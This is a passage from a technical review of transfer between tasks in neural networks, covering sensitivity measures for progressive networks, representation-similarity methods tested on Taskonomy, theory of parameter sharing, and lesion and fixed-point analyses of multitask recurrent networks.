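Average perturbation sensitivity (APS) measures how easily noise in one part of the network spoils its performance. The experimenters add random noise to one layer of one column, scaled to how much each feature normally varies, and find the noise variance σ²(i,k) that cuts the game score by half. The less noise this takes, the more the network depends on that layer:

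APS(i,k) = (1/σ²(i,k)) / Σ_j (1/σ²(i,j))

Suppose noise with a variance of 0.5 halves the score when added to the old column's second layer, while the same drop requires a variance of 2 in the new column's second layer. The inverses are 2 and 0.5, so the old column's share is 2/2.5, or 80 percent.

This takes many games to measure, so Rusu and colleagues mostly used a faster method, average Fisher sensitivity (AFS). It asks how much a tiny change in a feature would alter the network's choice of action. For feature m in layer i of column k,

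F(i,k,m) = E[ (∂ log π(a|s) / ∂ĥ_m)² ]

where π(a|s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in situation s, and ĥ_m is the feature's activity after normalisation. The average runs over the situations and actions that occur when the trained network plays the new game. A column's share of the sensitivity in a layer is then

AFS(i,k) = Σ_m F(i,k,m) / Σ_j Σ_m F(i,j,m)

The published formula differs slightly from the version above. It divides each feature's sensitivity by the total sensitivity of the features with the same index across all columns, although feature 3 of one column has no special relation to feature 3 of another. Layer scores computed that way would not add up to one, so the version above is probably the intended one. On the Pong variants described below, the two measures gave very similar results.

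Both measures are proportions, so an old column can score highly simply because the new column has learned little. They also classify each feature by the column it is in, so a second-layer feature in the new column counts as new even if it is built entirely from first-layer features of the old column. The scores for all layers therefore have to be read together.

### Pong, Atari and mazes

The networks learned by reinforcement learning, choosing actions from screen images and adjusting their weights to obtain more reward. The transfer score is the area under a network's learning curve, as a percentage of the area for a single column trained only on the new task. A score of 200 percent can come from faster learning as well as from better final performance. For each condition, Rusu and colleagues ran 25 training jobs with different random seeds and training settings, and averaged the best three.

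| Transfer score in percent (mean / median) | Pong variants | Atari games | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One column, new task only | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Old column, only the output layer retrained | 35 / 7 | 41 / 21 | 88 / 85 |
| Old column, all layers retrained | 181 / 160 | 133 / 110 | 235 / 112 |
| Two columns, the first random and frozen | 134 / 131 | 96 / 95 | 185 / 108 |
| Progressive network, two columns | 209 / 169 | 132 / 112 | 491 / 115 |
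| Progressive network, three columns | 222 / 183 | 140 / 111 | not reported |
| Progressive network, four columns | not reported | 141 / 116 | not reported |

Pong is a table-tennis video game. The experimenters made variants of it by flipping the picture, shrinking it, changing the background colour or adding noise, so they knew the tasks had something in common. The networks had two convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, followed by a fully connected layer.

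The layers a new column reused depended on the change. When the picture was flipped horizontally, the network reused both visual layers of the old column but largely relearned the fully connected layer, since the paddle and ball were in different places. When the picture was shrunk, it reused the first visual layer and learned a new second one. Only one of the eight first-layer filters seemed to matter, and it was enough to detect the ball's motion and the paddle's position.

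The direction of transfer also mattered. A network that went from ordinary Pong to noisy Pong had to relearn some of its first layer, presumably because the old filter did not work on noisy input. A network that went from noisy to ordinary Pong reused all the visual layers.

The Atari test used games with much less in common. The old columns learned Pong, River Raid or Seaquest, and the new column learned one of 12 other games. Transfer was positive for eight of the 12 and negative for two. Retraining an entire old network gave positive transfer for only five, although its average score was about the same as that of a two-column progressive network.

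Across 72 three-column networks, the most negative transfer occurred when the network depended completely on the old columns' visual features and learned no new ones. The most positive transfer occurred when it added new features to the old ones. Rusu and colleagues call this a "sweet spot" between heavy reliance on old features and heavy reliance on new ones. They suggest that old features may lead training quickly to a mediocre solution, or may support a workable strategy just well enough that the network never explores better ones.

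In the maze tasks, a player walks through a three-dimensional maze and collects apples or strawberries while avoiding mushrooms and lemons. The mean score was 491 percent but the median was 115, so a few mazes account for most of the mean. Transfer was smaller in the easy mazes, where rewards were plentiful and every kind of network learned quickly. The layer-by-layer analysis covered only Pong and Atari, so we don't know which layers were responsible for the large gains in the harder mazes.

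### Depending on a feature and benefiting from it

A high sensitivity score shows that the finished network depends on an old feature, but not that the feature helped. Suppose the old column contains a good detector for the ball, and a new network could learn an equally good one just as quickly. The progressive network may still use the old detector because it is already there. Its sensitivity score for the old column would be high, but its transfer score would be 100 percent, which means no benefit. In the Atari results, the greatest dependence even coincided with the greatest harm.

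That pattern is only a correlation, however, because nobody controlled how much each network depended on its old columns. If a new column fails to learn for some unrelated reason, the old columns' share of the sensitivity will rise and the score will be poor, even if the old features did no harm.

Sensitivity measured at the end of training can also miss a benefit that came earlier. Old features might help a player find its first rewards, then go unused once the new column learns better ones.

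To establish a benefit, one has to compare the progressive network with a single column trained from scratch. Even then, the gain may come from the progressive network's larger size rather than from what the old column learned. The network with a random, frozen first column tests for this. Its mean score on the Pong variants was 134 percent, roughly a third of the gain of the two-column progressive network, even though its first column had learned nothing. On Atari it scored 96 percent, so extra size alone did not help there. The difference between the scores with a trained and a random first column is better evidence that learned features were useful than the raw transfer score is.

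Experiments on much simpler tasks show why such controls matter. In *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, Yu and Guth (2026) trained an image classifier to memorise random labels, then gave it a different set of random labels for the same images. Knowing one set doesn't help in guessing the other, but after a short warm-up, each additional pass through the data in the first stage saved about one pass in the second. This was partly because the last layer's weights had grown to almost 24 times their original size. When Yu and Guth kept only these weights and scaled them back down, the speed-up disappeared. When they did the same with the convolutional layers, the speed-up remained, so it must have come from something in those layers' structure. An earlier study of medical images, *Transfusion* (2019), also found that the scale of pre-trained weights accounted for some of the faster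 learning, and that meaningful reuse of features was probably limited to the lowest layers.

A new column in a progressive network starts with fresh weights, so it does not inherit large weights directly. But a trained column may send it stronger signals than a random column does, and the adapter's learned scaling may not fully correct for the difference. A stricter control would use an old column trained on a meaningless task, much as Caruana shuffled the labels of his extra tasks.

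### Costs and later tests

The number of units grows linearly with the number of tasks, but the number of parameters grows quadratically, because every new column connects to all the earlier ones. With 12 columns, each layer has 66 pairs to connect. Rusu and colleagues found that networks with more columns used a smaller proportion of the old features, and that the newest column also mattered less. They concluded that many connections could probably be pruned.

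The order of the tasks is also built into the network, because only later tasks can use features from earlier ones. The results for noisy Pong suggest that changing the order can change transfer considerably. Someone also has to specify the task so that the finished network uses the right column.

Later comparisons found smaller benefits. Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano (2024), in *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*, measured forward transfer as

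(A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

where A is the average success rate during training and A₀ is that of a network trained from scratch. Zero means no benefit, and one is the maximum. Progressive networks scored −0.04 on a series of robot-arm tasks, 0.10 on ten versions of the game Space Invaders and 0.30 on seven versions of Freeway. Simply continuing to train one network scored −0.21, 0.73 and 0.64. Progressive networks thus avoided most of the harm on the robot tasks, but missed most of the available benefit on the games. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning*, obtained similarly low figures for progressive networks on the same three series (−0.04, −0.01 and 0.19). Both groups averaged ten runs, whereas the 2016 scores came from the best three of 25, and the tasks were different too, so the figures are not directly comparable.

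### What recent designs have kept

*LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (Kushawaha, Swikir and Abu-Dakka, 2026) kept the frozen columns but changed the lateral connections. Each connection passes the old columns' activity through a bottleneck made of two thin matrices, which have 2rd weights in total instead of the d² in a full matrix, where r is much smaller than d. A learned gate between zero and one then multiplies the result, so training can nearly shut off an unhelpful column.

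On 12 simulated robot-arm tasks, this network succeeded in 97.8 percent of attempts on average, compared with 90.3 percent for separate networks trained from scratch and 77.4 percent for an ordinary progressive network. The ordinary progressive network's average was low because it never succeeded on two tasks, assembly and shelf placement. On the other ten it averaged 92.9 percent, slightly better than the separate networks' 90.7. Always-open connections therefore seem to risk occasional total failure more than they reduce performance in general. We cannot tell from this comparison whether the gates or the bottlenecks prevented these failures, since the new design has both.

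Kushawaha and colleagues also measure how much each new column borrows. If c_j is the size of the signal that arrives from old column j, added up over the layers, and c_0 is the size of the new column's own signal, the transfer share of column j is

u_j = c_j / (c_0 + Σ_k c_k)

For a simulated robot that had to pick up a can, the share from the 12 earlier tasks fell from 42 to 25 percent as the number of demonstrations rose from 10 to 50, apparently because the new column needed the earlier features less when it had more data of its own. The network also did better than one trained from scratch at every amount of data tested, so in this case there is evidence that the new task both used the earlier features and benefited from them.

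For a real robot that learned to close a box, 80 percent of the signal came from old columns, but the experimenters report no version trained from scratch, so the benefit of reusing those columns is unknown. The transfer share is weaker evidence of dependence than the 2016 measures because it measures a signal's size, not its effect. If two old columns sent large signals that cancelled out, both would still have large shares.

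Malagón and colleagues tested their design in cases where they knew which old modules were useful. A new module takes as input the old modules' proposed actions instead of their hidden layers, so the number of parameters grows linearly with the number of tasks. An attention mechanism gives each old module a weight. When one old module could already play the game and four others acted at random, the mechanism gave most of its weight to the useful one, and learning sped up. When all five old modules were random, the new module learned about as well as it would have from scratch. In that case the final output soon depended only on the new module's internal policy, but the attention weights were spread evenly over the inputs, so someone who looked only at the weights might have concluded that the network was using all five old modules.

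Hu and colleagues avoid separate columns altogether. They keep one frozen set of base weights θ, store what each later task adds as a vector v_j of weight changes, and build the network for task k as

θ_k = θ + Σ_{j<k} α_j v_j + v_k

The learned factors α_j add up to one and show how much of each old vector goes into the mixture. They don't establish dependence either, because the new vector v_k can cancel any of the old ones. When the store is full, the method averages the two most similar vectors. This stops memory from growing but makes it harder to trace a piece of knowledge to the task it came from. The method's average forward transfer was 0.50, compared with 0.05 for progressive networks.

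*Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) warns that ordinary training may make a network rely too much on its frozen units, and compares several penalties and gates meant to limit this.

*When One Adapter Speaks for Many* (2026) describes a more direct test for models that add a small set of weights, called an adapter, for each task. The old adapters stay frozen while a new one learns the task. The new adapter is then frozen too, and only a gate that can switch it off is trained, with a penalty for leaving it on. If the gate closes and accuracy does not drop, the old adapters are sufficient for the new task. They may still offer no advantage over a new adapter trained without them.

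## Visual tasks compared by similarity of representation and by measured transfer

Researchers must train a progressive network on a new task to learn whether old features help with it. Repeating this for every pair of tasks takes a lot of computation, so some researchers instead take one trained network per task, compare how the networks respond to the same images, and predict transfer from the similarity of the responses. Computer vision is a good field for testing this method because Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) measured transfer directly for hundreds of pairs of tasks in *Taskonomy*.

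These are separate single-task networks that share no parameters. Comparing them therefore tests whether similar representations predict good transfer, but does not directly show which parts of a multi-task network the tasks share.

### A table of measured transfers

Taskonomy covers 26 tasks, from detecting edges and estimating depth to classifying scenes. The dataset contains 4 million photographs taken inside about 600 buildings, each labeled for every task. All the networks could therefore train on the same images, so differences in the images cannot explain differences in transfer. The main experiments used 120,000 of these images for training. Every network had the same large encoder, followed by a decoder suited to its task.

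To measure transfer from a source task s to a target task t, Zamir and colleagues froze the source encoder E_s and trained a small readout network D on its output:

D_{s→t} = argmin_D E[ L_t( D(E_s(I)), f_t(I) ) ]

Here, I is an image, f_t(I) is the correct answer for the target task, and L_t is that task's loss. The readout had only two convolutional layers and trained on at most 16,000 images. A large readout with plenty of data could learn the target task from almost any encoder, even one that passed on the raw image, so its success would be weak evidence about the source task.

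The losses of different tasks are not comparable, since one may be an angle and another a classification error. Zamir and colleagues therefore counted, for each target, how often one source beat another on the test images. If source A beats source B on 80 percent of images, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. They then computed the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios and scaled it to add up to one, which gave each source a score. With only these two sources, A would score 0.8 and B 0.2. These scores only rank the sources against each other, so the best source could still be worse than no transfer. To measure the benefit of transfer, they separately compared it with networks trained from scratch on the same small dataset.

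They trained about 3,000 readouts, including some that combined several sources, using 47,886 hours of GPU time. Features learned for surface normals (the directions in which surfaces face) helped depth estimation more than depth features helped the estimation of normals, even though normals can be calculated from depth. The rankings also correlated with results on two outside datasets, at 0.86 for scene classification and 0.82 for object classification.

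### Comparing responses instead of training readouts

Dwivedi and Roig (2019), in *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*, borrowed representation similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists use to compare brain activity with computer models. RSA tests whether two networks treat the same pairs of images as similar, without trying to match the networks' individual units.

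Suppose that two networks with three units each produce these responses to three images:

| Image | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2, 3) | (2, 1, 3) |
| 2 | (1, 3, 2) | (3, 1, 2) |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | (1, 3, 2) |

The dissimilarity of two images within a network is 1 − ρ, where ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two responses. In network A, images 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.5 and so a dissimilarity of 0.5, while images 1 and 3 have a correlation of −1 and a dissimilarity of 2. The full set is:

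| Pair of images | Dissimilarity in A | Rank in A | Dissimilarity in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The similarity of the networks is the Spearman correlation between the two columns of ranks. With n pairs and rank differences d, this is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. Images 1 and 2 are the most similar pair in both networks, but the least similar pair is different in each.

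Dwivedi and Roig measured the similarity of task representations using 500 images and the outputs of the Taskonomy encoders. For each of 17 target tasks, they compared the similarity scores of the possible sources with the measured transfer. The correlation averaged 0.70 (Pearson) or 0.76 (Spearman). The most similar source transferred best for only seven of the 17 targets, but it was among the best five for 16. A source chosen at random from the other 16 networks would be among the best five for about five targets.

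They also tested a new task, labeling every pixel in photographs from another dataset, Pascal VOC. Starting from the scene-classification network gave a score of 65.3 percent (the overlap between predicted and correct regions), compared with 60.8 percent from a random start. Starting from the networks trained to reproduce images or to find vanishing points gave about 59 percent, which was worse than a random start. RSA correctly ranked both of these networks low, but a similarity score doesn't show how low a network must rank before starting from it is worse than starting at random.

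RSA also gives the same score in both directions, so it cannot show whether transfer works better from normals to depth or from depth to normals. Dwivedi and Roig argue that this doesn't affect the ranking of sources for a given target. That is true for each target separately, but symmetry limits which rankings can occur together across targets. If A is more similar to B than to C, and C is more similar to A than to B, then B must be more similar to A than to C. Measured transfer can differ by direction, so its rankings need not follow this pattern.

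### A better score, and what it depends on

In *Duality Diagram Similarity* (2020), Dwivedi, Huang and colleagues treated RSA as one member of a family of scores:

S = g( f(D X Q_X), f(D Y Q_Y) )

X and Y hold the activity of the two networks, with one row per image. The matrices Q rescale the features, and the matrix D weights or centres the images. The function f computes a similarity or distance for every pair of images, and g compares the two resulting tables. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Yang and colleagues used on their task networks, is another member of the family.

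The researchers tried 36 combinations on the 17 Taskonomy tasks, using the same networks and images throughout. The average correlation with measured transfer ranged from 0.63 to 0.86, and RSA scored about 0.77. Much of the difference came from rescaling the features so that a few units with large values could not dominate. With one simple choice of f, rescaling raised the correlation from 0.63 to 0.84. The 0.86 may be a little optimistic because the researchers chose the best combinations on the same 17 tasks they used to measure it.

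Computing all the scores took less than two minutes, compared with roughly 4,500 GPU hours for the corresponding readouts. This comparison excludes the time needed to train the networks. Adding a new task to the comparison requires a network trained on that task, but Dwivedi and Roig had found that small networks trained on images of a single building gave similar rankings.

The correlation also depended on the images. For the Pascal VOC task, the best score had a correlation of 0.77 with transfer when the researchers used Pascal VOC images, but only 0.58 or 0.52 when they used images from other datasets.

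The method also correctly predicted which layers would work best for each type of task. In a network trained to recognise objects, the first block was most similar to networks for two-dimensional tasks, the third to those for three-dimensional tasks, and the fourth to those that identify objects and scenes. When Dwivedi and colleagues trained new decoders attached to each block, edge detection worked best from the first block, depth and surface normal estimation from the third, and pixel labelling from the fourth.

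### Ways a similarity score can mislead

Networks can look alike because of the images used to compare them. Two photographs of the same room have similar pixels, so the early layers of almost any network will respond to them similarly. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) points out that even random networks can get high similarity scores for this reason. This effect may partly explain why Dwivedi and Roig found very high similarity between all tasks after the first block, and groups of related tasks only deeper in the networks.

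Other errors come from noise and from limited samples. Linear CKA, computed after subtracting each unit's average, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖²_F / ( ‖XᵀX‖_F ‖YᵀY‖_F )

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that standard centered kernel alignment gives scores that are too high when units greatly outnumber images. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding noise or shuffling which items corresponded raised the standard score but not a corrected one. The bias arises partly because the standard formula counts each image's similarity to itself. RSA leaves out these self-similarities, and the 2020 study used a corrected comparison, so this bias should not explain the RSA results or those of the 2020 study.

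Noise can also lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers a copy of a representation with strong noise added in many extra dimensions. If the original has k dimensions and there are P inputs, the CKA between the original and the copy is at most about √(k/P). With four dimensions and 400 inputs, that is 0.1, even though the copy still contains everything in the original. A readout could learn to ignore the extra dimensions and transfer well. RSA has a related weakness. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that activity irrelevant to the task can dominate the comparison between two networks that do the same thing.

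Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that simple linear networks can have similar representations but compute different outputs, or compute the same outputs from dissimilar representations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) concludes that similar representations are sufficient for similar function. The two results seem to conflict because the papers assess function differently. Braun and colleagues consider what each complete network computes, while *Bridging* connects one network's representation to another's later layers, which measures what the representation could support. The second approach is more relevant to transfer, where a new readout replaces the old output layers.

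Chance differences between training runs add further uncertainty. In models of brain data, *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) attributes 57 to 69 percent of the variance in its similarity measures to the random seed. The Taskonomy comparisons used one network per task, so their correlations don't show how much retraining the networks would change the rankings.

### Why the same pair of tasks can help or hurt

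Even an accurate similarity score leaves out conditions that affect joint training. In *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020) studied hard parameter sharing. In the linear version, the prediction for task i is X_i B A_i, where X_i holds the inputs, B is the shared module (the trunk) with r outputs, and A_i is the head.

If r is at least as large as the number of tasks, the network can fit the data well without any transfer. With two tasks, for example, B can store each task's solution in a separate column, and each head can use only its own task's column. Wu and colleagues conclude that a designer must limit the shared module's capacity to make tasks share, but that too little capacity makes them interfere.

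Whether sharing then helps depends partly on the data. Suppose the correct weights are (1, 0) for a source task and (0.96, 0.28) for a target task. These solutions are very similar, with a cosine of 0.96. Let r = 1, and let the source have so much data that it fixes the shared direction at (1, 0). The target's head can only rescale this direction, so it can't use the second input. If both inputs vary equally in the target's data, the network fails to explain 8 percent of the variance in the target's labels. If the second input has 100 times the variance of the first, the network fails to explain 89 percent, even though the correct weights for both tasks are unchanged.

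Wu and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a simulation by pairing a target task with one of two source tasks. Both sources had the same correct weights, again with a cosine of about 0.96 to the target's, so comparing the correct solutions would have given them the same score. When the source's inputs varied mainly in the same directions as the target's, joint training helped. When they varied mainly in other directions, joint training hurt performance on the target at first and helped only once the source had many examples.

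Their theorem gives a condition under which joint training finds nearly correct weights for the target. Define

c = κ(X_t) · sin(θ_s, θ_t)

where θ_s and θ_t are the correct weights, and κ(X_t) is the ratio between the directions in which the target's data vary most and least. If c is at most 1/3 and the source has enough examples, the relative error in the target's weights is at most 6c + n/(1 − 3c), where n measures the noise in the target's labels. In plain terms, the solutions must be very similar, the target's data must spread fairly evenly in all directions, and the source must have a lot of data. The amount required grows with the fourth power of κ(X_t).

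This condition is strict. With a cosine of 0.96, the sine is 0.28, so κ(X_t) must be at most about 1.2. The simulation is far from meeting the condition, because its inputs varied about 100 times as much in some directions as in others. The theorem supports the general explanation, but it doesn't predict when the simulated source would start to help.

In a test on real text, Wu and colleagues trained an LSTM on six classification tasks, mostly about opinions in reviews. The joint network did best with a shared module of size 100, whereas the best sizes for the six separate networks added up to 1,205. Joint training raised average accuracy from 82.6 to 85.1 percent but lowered accuracy by two points on recognising subjective sentences and by seven on classifying questions.

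They then gave each task a learned matrix that transforms its word vectors before they enter the shared module, to align the tasks' data better. On five language tasks, this raised the average score of BERT, a large pre-trained transformer, by 2.35 points. It helped in seven of ten pairs of tasks. On the six smaller text tasks, the measured similarity of the data rose in all 15 pairs, and accuracy rose in 13 of them. The matrices also give each task some parameters of its own, which could account for part of the gain.

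Standley and colleagues note another reason readouts may not predict joint training. Taskonomy's readouts use only each encoder's high-level output, but tasks trained together may share useful features at any layer.

### Recent tests of prediction

Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, tested whether similarity of representation predicts how well two trained networks combine. They merged pairs of image classifiers by adding the weight changes from their fine-tuning. Across 392 merges, CKA had a correlation of only 0.25 with how well the merged network kept its accuracy. A more local measure counts how many of each image's ten nearest images are the same in both networks' representations. Its correlation was 0.67, or 0.70 when combined with an estimate of how far the networks' training methods allow them to agree. The 392 merges reuse a much smaller set of networks,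 so they are not independent tests. Merging also involves no further learning, unlike transfer in Taskonomy.

In a language model, *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) found a correlation of 0.31 between the similarity of two tasks' activity and the success of copying activity from one to the other, based on 56 pairs with only ten trials each. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reported a more favourable result. It represented each task by a vector extracted from the model's activity, and similar vectors helped predict how performance on 26 composite tasks would develop during training. The fit varied from almost perfect to moderate (R² of 0.99 for one task and 0.51 for another). But tasks that improve at the same time don't necessarily help each other, and the study did not train models with some tasks left out.

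Related tasks don't reliably produce similar representations either. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) trained pairs of networks on different sets of mathematical tasks. Average CKA was 0.29 when no tasks were related across the two sets and 0.36 when four pairs were, but it dipped at intermediate numbers of related pairs. Only seven of 12 comparisons between zero and four related pairs showed the expected increase.

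Measured transfer also depends on the model. In *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models*, Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on one of 13 visual tasks and tested them on the others without further training. They measured the change as a fraction of the room for improvement, so a rise from 90 to 93 percent with a ceiling of 95 counts as 0.6. Positive transfer grew as the models went from 3 to 32 billion parameters, while negative transfer followed no consistent trend. This does not necessarily contradict Wu and colleagues' advice to limit capacity. The models were already trained, and fine-tuning changed only a small number of their parameters, so the size of the whole model is not a good measure of the capacity available for the new task.

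Benchmarks can overstate how well prediction methods work. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) examined scores for choosing a pre-trained model for a new dataset. In common benchmarks, the same models tend to do well on every dataset, so simple rules that ignore the dataset can beat sophisticated scores. *Benchmarking Transferability* (Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh, 2025) likewise found that how well such scores perform varies with the experimental setup. The 2020 study did not include a fixed ranking of sources for all targets among the methods it compared, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.86 reflects relationships between particular tasks.

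For joint training, a more direct approach is to compare the tasks' gradients on the parameters they share, as *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) does within one multi-task network. This approach also has limits when the tasks have too little data in common. For chemical compounds, *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) recommends that at least 40 percent of the compounds appear in both tasks' data, and reports that below 30 percent the correlations are indistinguishable from noise. Other researchers compare the effects of perturbing recurrent networks, or the overlap between the components that two language tasks use. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) links this overlap to greater harm after fine-tuning.

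For the Taskonomy networks, comparing representations can identify a promising source task with little computation, provided that the comparison uses images from the target task. Testing whether that source is better than none still requires a network trained without it. A good result with a frozen encoder also does not establish that the two tasks would benefit from training together.

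## Recurrent networks trained on many cognitive tasks

The Taskonomy comparisons used a separate network for each task. If one network performs all the tasks, researchers can remove part of it and see which tasks it gets worse at. In 2019, a group of neuroscientists did this with a small recurrent network trained on 20 tasks, most of them borrowed from animal experiments, to learn how one neural circuit can serve so many purposes. Later researchers have used the same family of tasks to study shared and task-specific representations. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) worked out what the shared parts of such a network compute. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested whether tasks can still be separated when single units show no clear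 specialisation.

### One network, 20 tasks

The network has 256 units. At each time step it computes their activity h from their previous activity and the current input u. Leaving out noise, the update is

h_{t+1} = (1 − γ) h_t + γ σ(W_rec h_t + W_in u_t + b)

The activation function σ turns each unit's total input into activity, and γ sets how quickly the activity can change.

The network's input has three parts. The fixation signal indicates when the network should wait. The stimuli are directions on a circle, each in one of two modalities (motion and colour, for example). The rule input has one unit for each task, and the current task's unit stays on throughout the trial. The network's output is also a direction on a circle. All tasks share the same output weights, and only the weights from the rule units are task-specific by design.

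The tasks include:

- Go: respond in the direction of the stimulus once the fixation signal goes off.
- Anti: respond in the opposite direction.
- Memory Go and memory Anti: the same two tasks, except that the stimulus disappears before the response and the network has to remember it.
- Comparison: respond in the direction of the stronger of two stimuli. In the context version, both modalities show stimuli and the network has to ignore one modality.
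- Matching: respond, or hold still, depending on whether two successive stimuli have the same direction or belong to the same category.

The experimenters mixed the tasks at random during training, and the network learned all 20.

They then measured each unit's task variance, TV_i(A), which is how much the activity of unit i varies across the stimulus conditions of task A when there is no noise. A unit that responds differently to different directions in the Anti task has a high task variance for Anti. To compare two tasks, they used the fractional task variance:

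FTV_i(A, B) = (TV_i(A) − TV_i(B)) / (TV_i(A) + TV_i(B))

A score of 1 means the unit's activity varies only in task A, −1 means it varies only in task B, and 0 means it varies equally in both. If the variance is 0.9 in task A and 0.1 in task B, the score is 0.8.

Like other measures of selectivity, task variance does not show whether the network uses the information a unit carries. It can also be low for a unit whose steady activity matters, such as one that stays on throughout a task and keeps other units silent.

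### Clusters and lesions

The experimenters used a clustering algorithm to group units with similar task variances. In their example network, this gave about 15 clusters, each active in a different subset of tasks. They then silenced one cluster at a time and retested the network on all 20 tasks.

One cluster was specialised for the Anti tasks, and two others for comparisons in the first and second modality. Another was used for comparisons with a delay between the stimuli, which require working memory, and for those without a delay. The clusters thus corresponded more to processes that several tasks need than to individual tasks.

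The two context tasks gave the clearest result. Their fractional task variance had three peaks, at 1, −1 and 0, so the units formed three groups. Silencing the first group made the network fail when it had to attend to the first modality but left the other comparison tasks intact. Silencing the second group did the same for the second modality, making this a double dissociation. Silencing the third group impaired every comparison task. Judging by the weights, the first two groups inhibit each other, and both send signals to the third. The instruction to attend to the second modality also has strong negative weights to the first group, which appears to shut that group off.

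So within one small network, two tasks used separate units to select the relevant input and shared units to make the decision. But how specialised the units look depends partly on the training history, even when the tasks are the same. In another experiment, networks learned tasks one after another, using a method that protected the weights earlier tasks relied on. Most units then varied about equally in the two context tasks, and the distribution had only small peaks at the extremes. Recordings from the frontal cortex of monkeys performing similar tasks also showed a single broad peak.

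### Adding and subtracting instructions

If the network builds tasks from common processes, it might be possible to assemble one task from the instructions for others. Memory Anti, for example, should be Anti plus whatever distinguishes memory Go from Go. The experimenters tested this by leaving the instruction unit for memory Anti off and setting the others to

Anti + memory Go − Go

The network then performed the memory Anti task well, but several other combinations failed. A similar sum worked for one of the context tasks with a delay.

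The network's activity had the same structure. For each task, the experimenters averaged the activity near the end of the stimulus over all stimuli to get one vector. The difference between the vectors for Go and memory Go was very similar to the difference between those for Anti and memory Anti, and this held across many independently trained networks.

The sums failed for the four matching tasks. These tasks look just as suitable for this arithmetic, since they differ in whether the network compares directions or categories and whether it responds to a match or a mismatch. The network had apparently not learned them as combinations of these two choices. A successful sum is good evidence that tasks share processes, because the test changes the input and measures behaviour, but we can't infer from a task's description that the network divides it up in the same way.

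### Dynamical motifs

The 2019 lesion experiments showed that certain groups of units serve certain tasks. To find out what these groups do, Driscoll and colleagues studied networks trained on 15 of the 20 tasks. They simplified the stimuli, which ruled out the other five.

Their method relies on fixed points. A fixed point is a pattern of activity that the network's update leaves almost unchanged while the input stays constant. If nearby activity moves towards it, the fixed point is an attractor, and the network can use it as a memory. A ring of fixed points can store an angle, because the activity stays wherever on the ring it settles. Near other fixed points, activity moves away in some directions, which is useful for decisions. A dynamical motif is a pattern of movement around a set of fixed points that carries out a particular computation.

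In a network trained only on memory Go, the stimulus moves the activity to a position that depends on the stimulus angle. When the stimulus disappears, the activity settles on a ring. The ring initially lies in directions that don't affect the output, so the network stores the angle without responding. When the fixation signal goes off, the ring tilts into directions that do affect the output, and the network responds.

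To find out whether two tasks share a motif, Driscoll and colleagues changed one instruction gradually into the other. For inputs u₁ and u₂, they set

u = α u₁ + (1 − α) u₂

and moved α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. At each step they located the fixed points again and followed the one closest to where the activity ended up. If this point moved smoothly and its stability did not change, they counted the motif as shared. If it jumped, they counted the two motifs as distinct.

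In a network trained on memory Go and memory Anti, an unstable point sent the activity in different directions during the stimulus, depending on the task. After that, both tasks used the same ring. In the 15-task networks, several tasks that require remembering an angle shared one ring, while two category-matching tasks shared a pair of point attractors, which store only the category. The procedure could also show that tasks did not share fixed points, as with Anti and a version of Go that requires an immediate response, whose fixed points during the stimulus were different, with a clear jump between them.

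The instruction selects a motif partly by setting where the activity starts. Before the stimulus appeared, each instruction moved the activity to a different region. Activity for tasks with similar computations started close together, and the same stimulus then moved it in similar directions.

Networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, still shared motifs, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing. Wu and colleagues had shown that a network with enough capacity can fit its tasks without any transfer between them, but evidently such a network can still share motifs. Driscoll and colleagues suggest that the sharing comes from the overlapping structure of the tasks, and that training by gradient descent may contribute.

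The procedure is better at showing that a motif is shared than that it isn't. Another path between the two instructions might avoid the jump, and nobody can check every path. A smooth path is not conclusive either, because it passes through mixed instructions that the network never received in training. It also doesn't show that the network uses the same units at both ends. Driscoll and colleagues tested this separately by silencing six clusters in one 128-unit network. Without the cluster for delayed responses, the ring no longer tilted towards the output, and performance fell only on tasks with a delayed response. Fixed points in the stimulus period of the same tasks barely moved. These lesions were selected examples, and in two of them the researchers had to combine neighbouring clusters, because the boundary between clusters depends on an arbitrary threshold.

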